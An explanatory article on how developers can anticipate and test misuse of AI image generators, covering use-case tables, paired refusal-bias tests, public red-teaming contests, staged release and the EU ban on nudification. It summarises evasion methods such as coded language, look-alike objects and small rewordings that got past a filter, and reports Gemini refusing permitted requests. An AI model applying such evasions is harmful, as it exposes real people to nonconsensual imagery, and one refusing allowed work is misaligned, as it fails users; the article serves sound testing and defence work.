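OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations, but postponed it in the spring of 2026, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

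Both sides sometimes confuse a loose rule with a weak guardrail. Mindgard's gory pictures of women violated OpenAI's policy, so they are evidence of poor enforcement and don't help much in judging whether the policy was too permissive. A developer could allow bikinis in catalogs and still put much more effort into stopping bikini pictures of women who haven't consented.

But a narrower rule is often harder to enforce. A filter that bans all bikinis only has to recognize a bikini, while one that bans only bikini pictures of real women made without their consent also has to determine whether the woman is real and whether she consented, which the picture may not show. Some users in the Google thread proposed looser rules for adults who verify their age. That would help keep sexual material away from children, but a verified adult could still upload a photograph of a colleague without her consent.

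## How can developers anticipate the attempts?

Developers can list who will use an image generator, what for, and who else the pictures will affect, even though they can't list every possible prompt. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, designed a table for this purpose. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) recommended that developers and auditors of high-impact systems fill it in.

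### Listing the people and the uses

The columns of Mitchell's table separate a system's users from the people it affects, and divide both groups into intended and unintended. Unintended users include malicious people and people the developer forgot about. The rows cover intended uses, unintended uses (those that are harmful and those the developer never considered), and out-of-scope uses, for which the system doesn't work.

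The entries below are illustrations for a general image generator, not Mitchell's own.

| | Intended users | Unintended users | Intended people affected | Unintended people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | A teacher wants a firefighter, a white family or a German soldier in 1943 | A child makes a birthday card on a parent's account | A grandmother gets a retouched photograph of herself | Groups that the default pictures leave out |
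| Unintended uses | A journalist compares the answers for white and Black families | A racist makes propaganda | A viewer mistakes an illustration for a news photograph | A woman finds that a stranger has undressed her in a picture |
| Out-of-scope uses | A historian treats a generated picture as evidence of who served in an army | An amateur detective asks for a suspect's face | The historian's readers | An innocent man who looks like the generated suspect |

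Google could have foreseen Gemini's failures in 2024 from two of these entries. The teacher's requests include the soldier, which a model gets wrong if it follows a blanket rule to show a range of people, and the white family, which Gemini refused to draw. Google could also have seen from the journalist's comparison that any difference in how Gemini treated groups would become public.

Google seems to have thought about a third entry, the groups that default pictures leave out. In an essay for Time, Mitchell credited the company with foreseeing that Gemini might overrepresent white people, but criticized its "one size fits all" approach for ignoring other foreseeable uses, such as historical pictures. She guessed that the people best at foreseeing uses had too little power at Google. She had reason to think badly of the company and was writing after the failure, but she had designed the table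 years earlier, and it is easy to predict that people will ask a picture tool for historical scenes.

She testified to a more general reason why companies skip this work: "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist." Google gave promotions and raises for launches, so she and her colleagues turned some of their safety work into something the company could launch, the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and compares its performance across groups. A developer could similarly tie safety work to launches by refusing to launch an image generator until someone has filled in the table and tested its entries.

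The training data can suggest entries too. Mitchell argues that if it includes pictures of children, the model can probably draw children, so a developer should plan for that whatever the product is for. But a lack of examples in the data doesn't justify leaving an entry out, because researchers disagree about whether a model can produce things that have no counterpart in its data.

A table like this lists problems one at a time, but users combine them. Its 12 entries form 66 pairs, which a team could review in an afternoon. One pair, the racist propagandist and the stranger's photograph, comes close to the swastika bikinis that users later requested from Grok.

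### Turning the entries into tests

Each entry needs its own measure of success. In Mitchell's example of cancer detection, a developer who wants to miss fewer cancers in women should look at recall, the share of real cancers that the system finds, calculated separately for women. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, doesn't measure how many cancers the system misses. For the woman whose photograph a stranger uploads, recall matters most, because it measures the share of forbidden edits that the checks stop. For the teacher, the rate at which the tool refuses allowed requests matters most. A single overall score could hide the fact that the tool protects the woman by refusing the teacher's allowed requests.

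To test how a generator handles race, a developer can cross it with four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Examples | How to test it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | A family at a picnic | Generate many pictures from one prompt and count | The mix fits the developer's stated aim |
| Explicit | A white family at a picnic; a Black family at a picnic | Change only the race | The tool draws what the user described, equally often for each group |
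| Exclusive | A concert crowd of only white people; one of only Black people | Change only the race | As above, and adding "only" causes no extra refusals |
| Historical | A German soldier in 1943; a courtier in the Mali Empire in 1330 | Change the setting | The people fit the place and period |

Gemini would probably have passed the unspecified test, since Google had tuned it to show a range of people. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the tuning worked. The historical test would have caught the soldiers, and the explicit test would have caught the refusals. Techstrong AI, citing The New York Times, reported that Gemini refused to draw white couples but drew Black and Chinese ones. Testing a third group shows which group the tool treats differently. With only two, a tester can't tell whether it treats one unusually badly or the other unusually well.

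Developers can generate the pictures for this kind of testing quickly. With 100 scenes and the seven racial categories in OpenAI's 2025 figures, the explicit and exclusive tests need 700 pictures each, and the historical test needs 100. Generating 20 pictures for each of 100 unspecified prompts adds 2,000. At six seconds a picture, generating all 3,500 would take less than six hours, though checking them would take longer.

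### A paired test with 100 prompts

Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts, each with a white version and a Black version that are otherwise identical. The tool refuses only the white version of 37 prompts, only the Black version of two, and both versions of three. It draws both versions of the other 58.

| | Tool refuses the Black version | Tool draws the Black version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
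| Tool refuses the white version | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Tool draws the white version | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The tool refuses 40 of the white versions (37 + 3), a rate of 40%, and 5 of the Black versions (2 + 3), a rate of 5%. The difference is 35 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain it, the developer can use McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare two models on the same prompts. It ignores the 61 pairs in which both versions got the same answer and considers only the 39 that differed. The subtraction shows why:

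(37 + 3)/100 − (2 + 3)/100 = (37 − 2)/100

The tool refused both versions of three prompts, which add equally to the two rates and cancel out. It drew both versions of another 58, which don't enter the calculation. Neither kind of pair gives evidence about which race the tool treats worse.

If race made no difference, each of the 39 remaining pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 37 to 2, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 39 + 741)/2³⁹, or about one in 350 million. Here 1, 39 and 741 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two heads in 39 coin tosses.

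The test still works if a generator refuses some requests at random. Some pairs will get different answers by chance, but about as many in one direction as in the other. These random differences can hide a real bias, but they will rarely make an unbiased generator look heavily biased.

Pairing also helps testers detect smaller differences. If a tool were given 100 pairs of prompts, it might refuse both versions of 40, only the white version of eight, and only the Black version of one. The refusal rates would be 48% and 41%. Between two unrelated sets of 100 prompts, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in three. McNemar's test instead compares the eight with the one, and a split at least that uneven would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. Pairing makes this possible by removing the variation that comes from some prompts being more likely than others to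 trigger refusals, which is most of the variation in this example.

McNemar's test can give a very small probability even when the difference is small. If the same 39 pairs had differed in a test of 10,000 prompts, the probability would be the same, but the gap would be only 0.35 percentage points. A developer should therefore report the size of the gap as well. In the example with 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 25 to 45 points.

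The calculation assumes that the prompts are reasonably independent. A hundred prompts about weddings could all trigger the same rule, so the set needs variety. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Seven groups form 21 pairs, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold by luck would be about 66%. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by 21, to about 0.24%. The split of 37 to 2 would easily meet this stricter threshold.

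The test can't identify the cause of the difference, so the developer has to read the 37 prompts. If most of them contain "only", a filter may be wrongly flagging the phrase "only white people" as a slogan. The developer also has to look at the pictures, because a count of refusals won't include cases where the tool draws a Black family when asked for a white one. If the developer has decided to treat certain slogans differently, it should mark those pairs before running the test so that staff can't explain away an embarrassing result as an exception.

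### Outside testers and public challenges

A developer's own staff tend to test what they already thought of. Hired red-teamers can bring knowledge that the company lacks, as the expert who reviewed OpenAI's pictures for biological risk did. They can also work on a generator before its release, but they are usually a small group. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Nibbler* that private red-teaming also keeps the public from comparing systems' failures and from having a say in which guardrails are adequate.

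Adversarial Nibbler was a public contest whose first round ran from July to October 2023. Participants looked for prompts that seemed harmless but produced unsafe pictures. For each prompt, the site showed up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without naming the models. To submit a harmful picture, participants had to say what method they had used, what the picture really showed, what kind of harm it involved, and which group it targeted. The site saved all attempts, including those that participants didn't submit.

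The round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures, about 1,500 of which have detailed human labels. Fourteen professional raters checked the submissions, five to each. On examples with known answers, the raters correctly judged whether the picture was safe 92% of the time, but whether the prompt was safe only 82% of the time. People evidently find it harder to agree on whether a prompt is safe than on whether a picture is.

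The contest was open in principle, but only 214 people tried a prompt, and 88 submitted one. Judging by visits to the website, more than half were in North America and almost none in Africa. The organizers recruited mainly academics, offering places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish. People drawn by those rewards may be inventive, but their motives differ from those of someone who wants to humiliate a classmate.

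The design also left out mistaken refusals, because participants had to submit a harmful picture and a refusal doesn't produce one. A participant who came across Gemini's refusal to draw a white family, for example, would have had nothing to submit.

By 2025, the contest had run for four rounds and collected 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them unique. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, used language models to expand the collection. They picked 1,000 prompts, split equally between sexual content, violence, hate and bias because the original set had eight times as many sexual prompts as hateful ones. They then had four language models write variations based on seven methods that participants had used. This gave 27,650 new prompts rather than the planned 28,000, because the language models refused to write some. The number of places mentioned rose from 58 to 535.

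Two of the seven methods, coded language and naming harmless things that look like harmful ones, mostly come from people trying to get round a filter. The other five also occur in ordinary requests. Vagueness was the most common of the five. The prompt "Friday prayers", for example, produced images of only Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays. A developer who looks only for suspicious users would miss such problems.

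Swapping one demographic group for another was among the rarest methods in the collection, though Gemini's critics later used it. Developers therefore can't rely on a contest to test pairs of prompts that differ only in the group named.

The new prompts worked about as well as the human ones. The average success rate was 31%, 36% or 12%, depending on which of three automatic classifiers, which look for different things, was used to measure it. The tests used the same old image models as the contest, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

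Later methods don't need the human prompts. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* describes a loop in which one model writes a prompt, the generator draws it, and a second model scores the picture and explains the score. The first model then revises the prompt and tries again. A developer can run this overnight on every new version, but the scores guide the prompts only toward problems the second model can detect. If that model doesn't recognize a regional hate symbol, its scores won't lead the loop to pictures of it, whereas a person from that region might notice the symbol at once.

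### Retesting old failures

Developers can also collect past incidents, including their competitors', and test every new version against them. A useful set for an image generator would include unfinished signs, the stick figure that was given a race, the people who appeared alongside the potato kings, soldiers in 1943, and edits of religious dress. Such tests are good at catching faults that come back after an update.

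Fixed sets of test prompts are poor at finding anything new, and a developer can pass them without solving the problem. If engineers see the exact prompts, they may fix only those, as seems to have happened when Mindgard's small changes got past OpenAI's block. It helps if one team writes new variations for each release and doesn't show them to the engineers who build the filters.

One try per prompt isn't enough either. To be fairly sure of catching a fault that appears in one picture out of 20, the developer would need to generate about 60 pictures from the same prompt.

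### Releasing in stages and watching afterward

In a staged release, the developer first offers a generator to a small share of users, or without its riskiest features, and expands access if nothing goes badly wrong. If OpenAI had started with 1% of the 3 billion images people were making each week in September 2026, a one-in-a-million fault would still have appeared about 30 times in the first week, more often than in any affordable test before launch.

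Someone still has to notice the fault, however, and the first users may not resemble the later ones. Paying customers who edit product photographs won't reveal what happens when strangers can request pictures in public replies. Limiting a feature, as xAI did early on with Spicy edits of uploaded photographs, gives developers time, but they won't gain much unless they use it to test what happens without the limit.

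How much testing a developer may leave to the public depends on whom the mistakes harm. SIIA, a software industry trade association, points out in its post *The Gemini Image-Generator Takedown as a Case Study in Responsible AI* that OpenAI and Microsoft kept ChatGPT available while they fixed its early faults, so the public in effect took part in the testing. Google instead withdrew Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. The association considers both prevention before release and adjustment afterward part of responsible practice, and warns against "heavy-handed regulations".

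Developers can reasonably learn about bad defaults from users after release. When Google's image generator produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers, the result was mostly embarrassing for Google, and switching off the feature kept the embarrassment from growing. This approach is much harder to justify for fake nudes, because the woman in the picture never agreed to take part in a test, and withdrawing the feature doesn't remove the copies people have already saved. A developer should therefore have strong evidence that its prohibitions on sexual images of real people work before it lets anyone upload a photograph.

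Monitoring after launch can catch changes that earlier tests could not. Raghavan wrote that Gemini had become overcautious "over time", so a paired test before launch might have found nothing. Repeating the same 100 pairs every week would have shown the gap as it developed. A developer can also track which subjects attract the most refusals, look for the same odd wording in prompts from many accounts, and have people review a random sample of pictures.

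In a thread on X that Techstrong AI summarized, Mitchell also recommended giving users a way to send feedback. Feedback is especially useful for mistaken refusals and silent changes, because the user knows what they wanted. It is nearly useless for nonconsensual pictures, since the user got what they asked for and the victim may not have an account. A reporting form open to anyone would help victims, though they can only report pictures they know about.

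### What a user may override

Tests reveal conflicts between a request and a guardrail, but the developer has to decide which one should win. The following order would avoid both of the faults that Google admitted:

1. If the request breaks a prohibition, refuse it or draw something milder.
2. Otherwise, follow whatever the user states.
3. For details the user left out, follow what the setting implies.
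4. Apply a default only to what is still open.

The prompt "a firefighter" reaches the fourth step, so the tool may show a range of people. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" stops at the third step. If a user asks for Black actors as the American Founding Fathers for a musical poster, the second step settles it, regardless of the historical record. A request to undress a colleague stops at the first step.

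Whether users should be able to override a rule depends on whom it affects. A default might determine how an imaginary veterinarian looks, and the user is the best judge of that. The ban on fake nudes protects a real person outside the conversation, so the user can't waive it for her, even by claiming that she agreed. This principle is less clear for prohibitions that mainly protect the user, such as some on self-harm, and developers need a separate justification for those.

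The third step is the hardest to build. Mitchell gave the example of a user who asks for a picture of a pope. The user might want someone who resembles the popes of history, or might want to imagine a different church. Mitchell suggested treating the generator as a system of several parts, with classifiers that estimate what the user wants and whether the request is ambiguous. If it is, the tool could return some pictures of each kind or ask the user to clarify.

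She also wanted the system to recognize malicious requests. Developers should expect much worse results on that task, because a short prompt often reveals its setting but rarely the user's purpose.

The order is easy to test. For each default, the developer can write a request that explicitly contradicts it. The tool should comply, and if it doesn't, the default is working as an unannounced prohibition. For each prohibition, the developer can write requests that insist, give a reason or claim permission. The tool should still refuse these requests or tone them down, because a prohibition that users can override this way is only a default.

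### Whether to publish the rules

A developer can publish the order above without giving anything away. The harder question is how much to publish about the rules themselves.

Mitchell argued in her testimony that transparency makes it clear who is responsible for a system's behavior and helps users trust it to the right degree. Transparency also affects developers, because a company that has to report refusal rates for each racial group has a strong incentive to measure them and fix any gap beforehand. If Google had expected to publish such figures for Gemini, it would have had to test requests for images of white people, such as a white family.

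Openness can also help people who want forbidden pictures. An exact rule about swimwear shows them the limit, and some will go right up to it. But the rule saves them little work, because they can often find the limit within minutes by trying. Publishing details of enforcement, such as the score at which a classifier blocks a picture, could save them days.

Mitchell pointed out that transparency doesn't require showing everything to everyone. A developer can give sensitive details to accredited organizations or agencies and publish the rest. For an image generator, the division might look like this:

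| Information | For the public | For outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of picture the developer forbids | Yes | Yes |
| What the tool adds when a user leaves race or gender open | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal rates for each group in paired tests | Yes | Yes, with the prompts |
| Filter wording and classifier thresholds | No | Yes |
| A way round a guardrail that still works | No | Yes |
| A way round a guardrail that no longer works | The kind of fault | Yes |

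Publishing the defaults will start arguments, because no mix of races in pictures of "a doctor" will please everyone. But keeping them secret didn't prevent the arguments about DALL·E 2 and Gemini, and it let critics assume the worst.

Auditors will reduce suspicion only if the critics trust them. A report from a firm that the developer chose and paid might persuade a regulator but is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the company dislikes white people. Publishing the paired prompts after each round of tests would reduce suspicion more, since anyone could then rerun them, but the developer would have to write new prompts for the next round.

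### What European law expects

For some kinds of picture, anticipating misuse is now a legal duty in the European Union. The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A company therefore can't advertise one use and rely on its terms of service to argue that it intended another.

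*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, added two bans to the Act. One covers AI systems that produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since December 2, 2026.

If a general image generator isn't intended to make such pictures, its provider breaks the ban only if the forbidden result is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent that result, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

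An explanatory passage in the regulation, recital 12, gives examples of safeguards. Most correspond to layers that large developers already use.

| Safeguard in the recital | What it could mean for an image generator |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removing sexual images from the training data |
| Refusal training | Training the model to decline to undress people |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Hidden instructions that keep people clothed |
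| Runtime prompt guardrails | Checking the text and any uploaded photograph together |
| Content classification and filtering | Checking the finished picture |
| Usage restrictions | Limiting who can edit photographs of people |
| Abuse detection | Noticing a series of edits that each remove some clothing |
| Notice and action | Letting the person in the picture report it, and acting on the report |

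A developer could use all eight measures on the list and still fall short. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also take account of circumvention that a provider could reasonably foresee and that needs no significant technical modification. This seems to include rewording a request or editing in small steps, but probably not retraining a downloaded model.

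The regulation sets no threshold for how rare a forbidden picture has to be. In OpenAI's September test of Sunburst, 0.52% of hostile sexual prompts resulted in an unsafe picture. If each try had that chance independently, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 41% chance of getting at least one. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that makes the result "reproducible", or the safeguards less than reliable. A developer with dated tests and a record of its fixes will be better able to address that question than one with only a policy.

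The ban is narrower than many developers' own rules. It doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts stay covered, so it would not apply to many of the bikini edits that spread on X in January. It also doesn't cover nudes of invented adults, cartoonish pictures, or edits that remove a hijab. A retoucher may change the background of an existing nude photograph, because that doesn't expose more of the person.

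Open models get some allowance but aren't exempt. Under the recital, corrective measures must be reasonable for the particular system, including how its provider distributes it. A provider that runs its own website can watch for misuse and suspend accounts, whereas one that has released its model for download can't. But if a single plain sentence is enough to make a model undress someone, as it was for seven of the nine models that AI Forensics tested, the provider will struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

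The regulation also affects testing. Recital 13 allows red-teaming for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defense for it, so a developer needs legal advice in each country before asking anyone to test that prohibition directly. A new article lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as people's race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination and synthetic or anonymized data wouldn't be enough. The article doesn't require them to look for bias. A paired test on invented families shouldn't need such data.

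Breaking either ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million, and a startup with a turnover of €2 million could face one of up to €140,000.

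National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the bans, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the bans work, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Until the guidelines are final, the duty to correct reported misuse is among the easiest to act on. A provider that does nothing about a report like Mindgard's to OpenAI in May 2026 now risks a fine if the report concerns realistic nudes of identifiable people.
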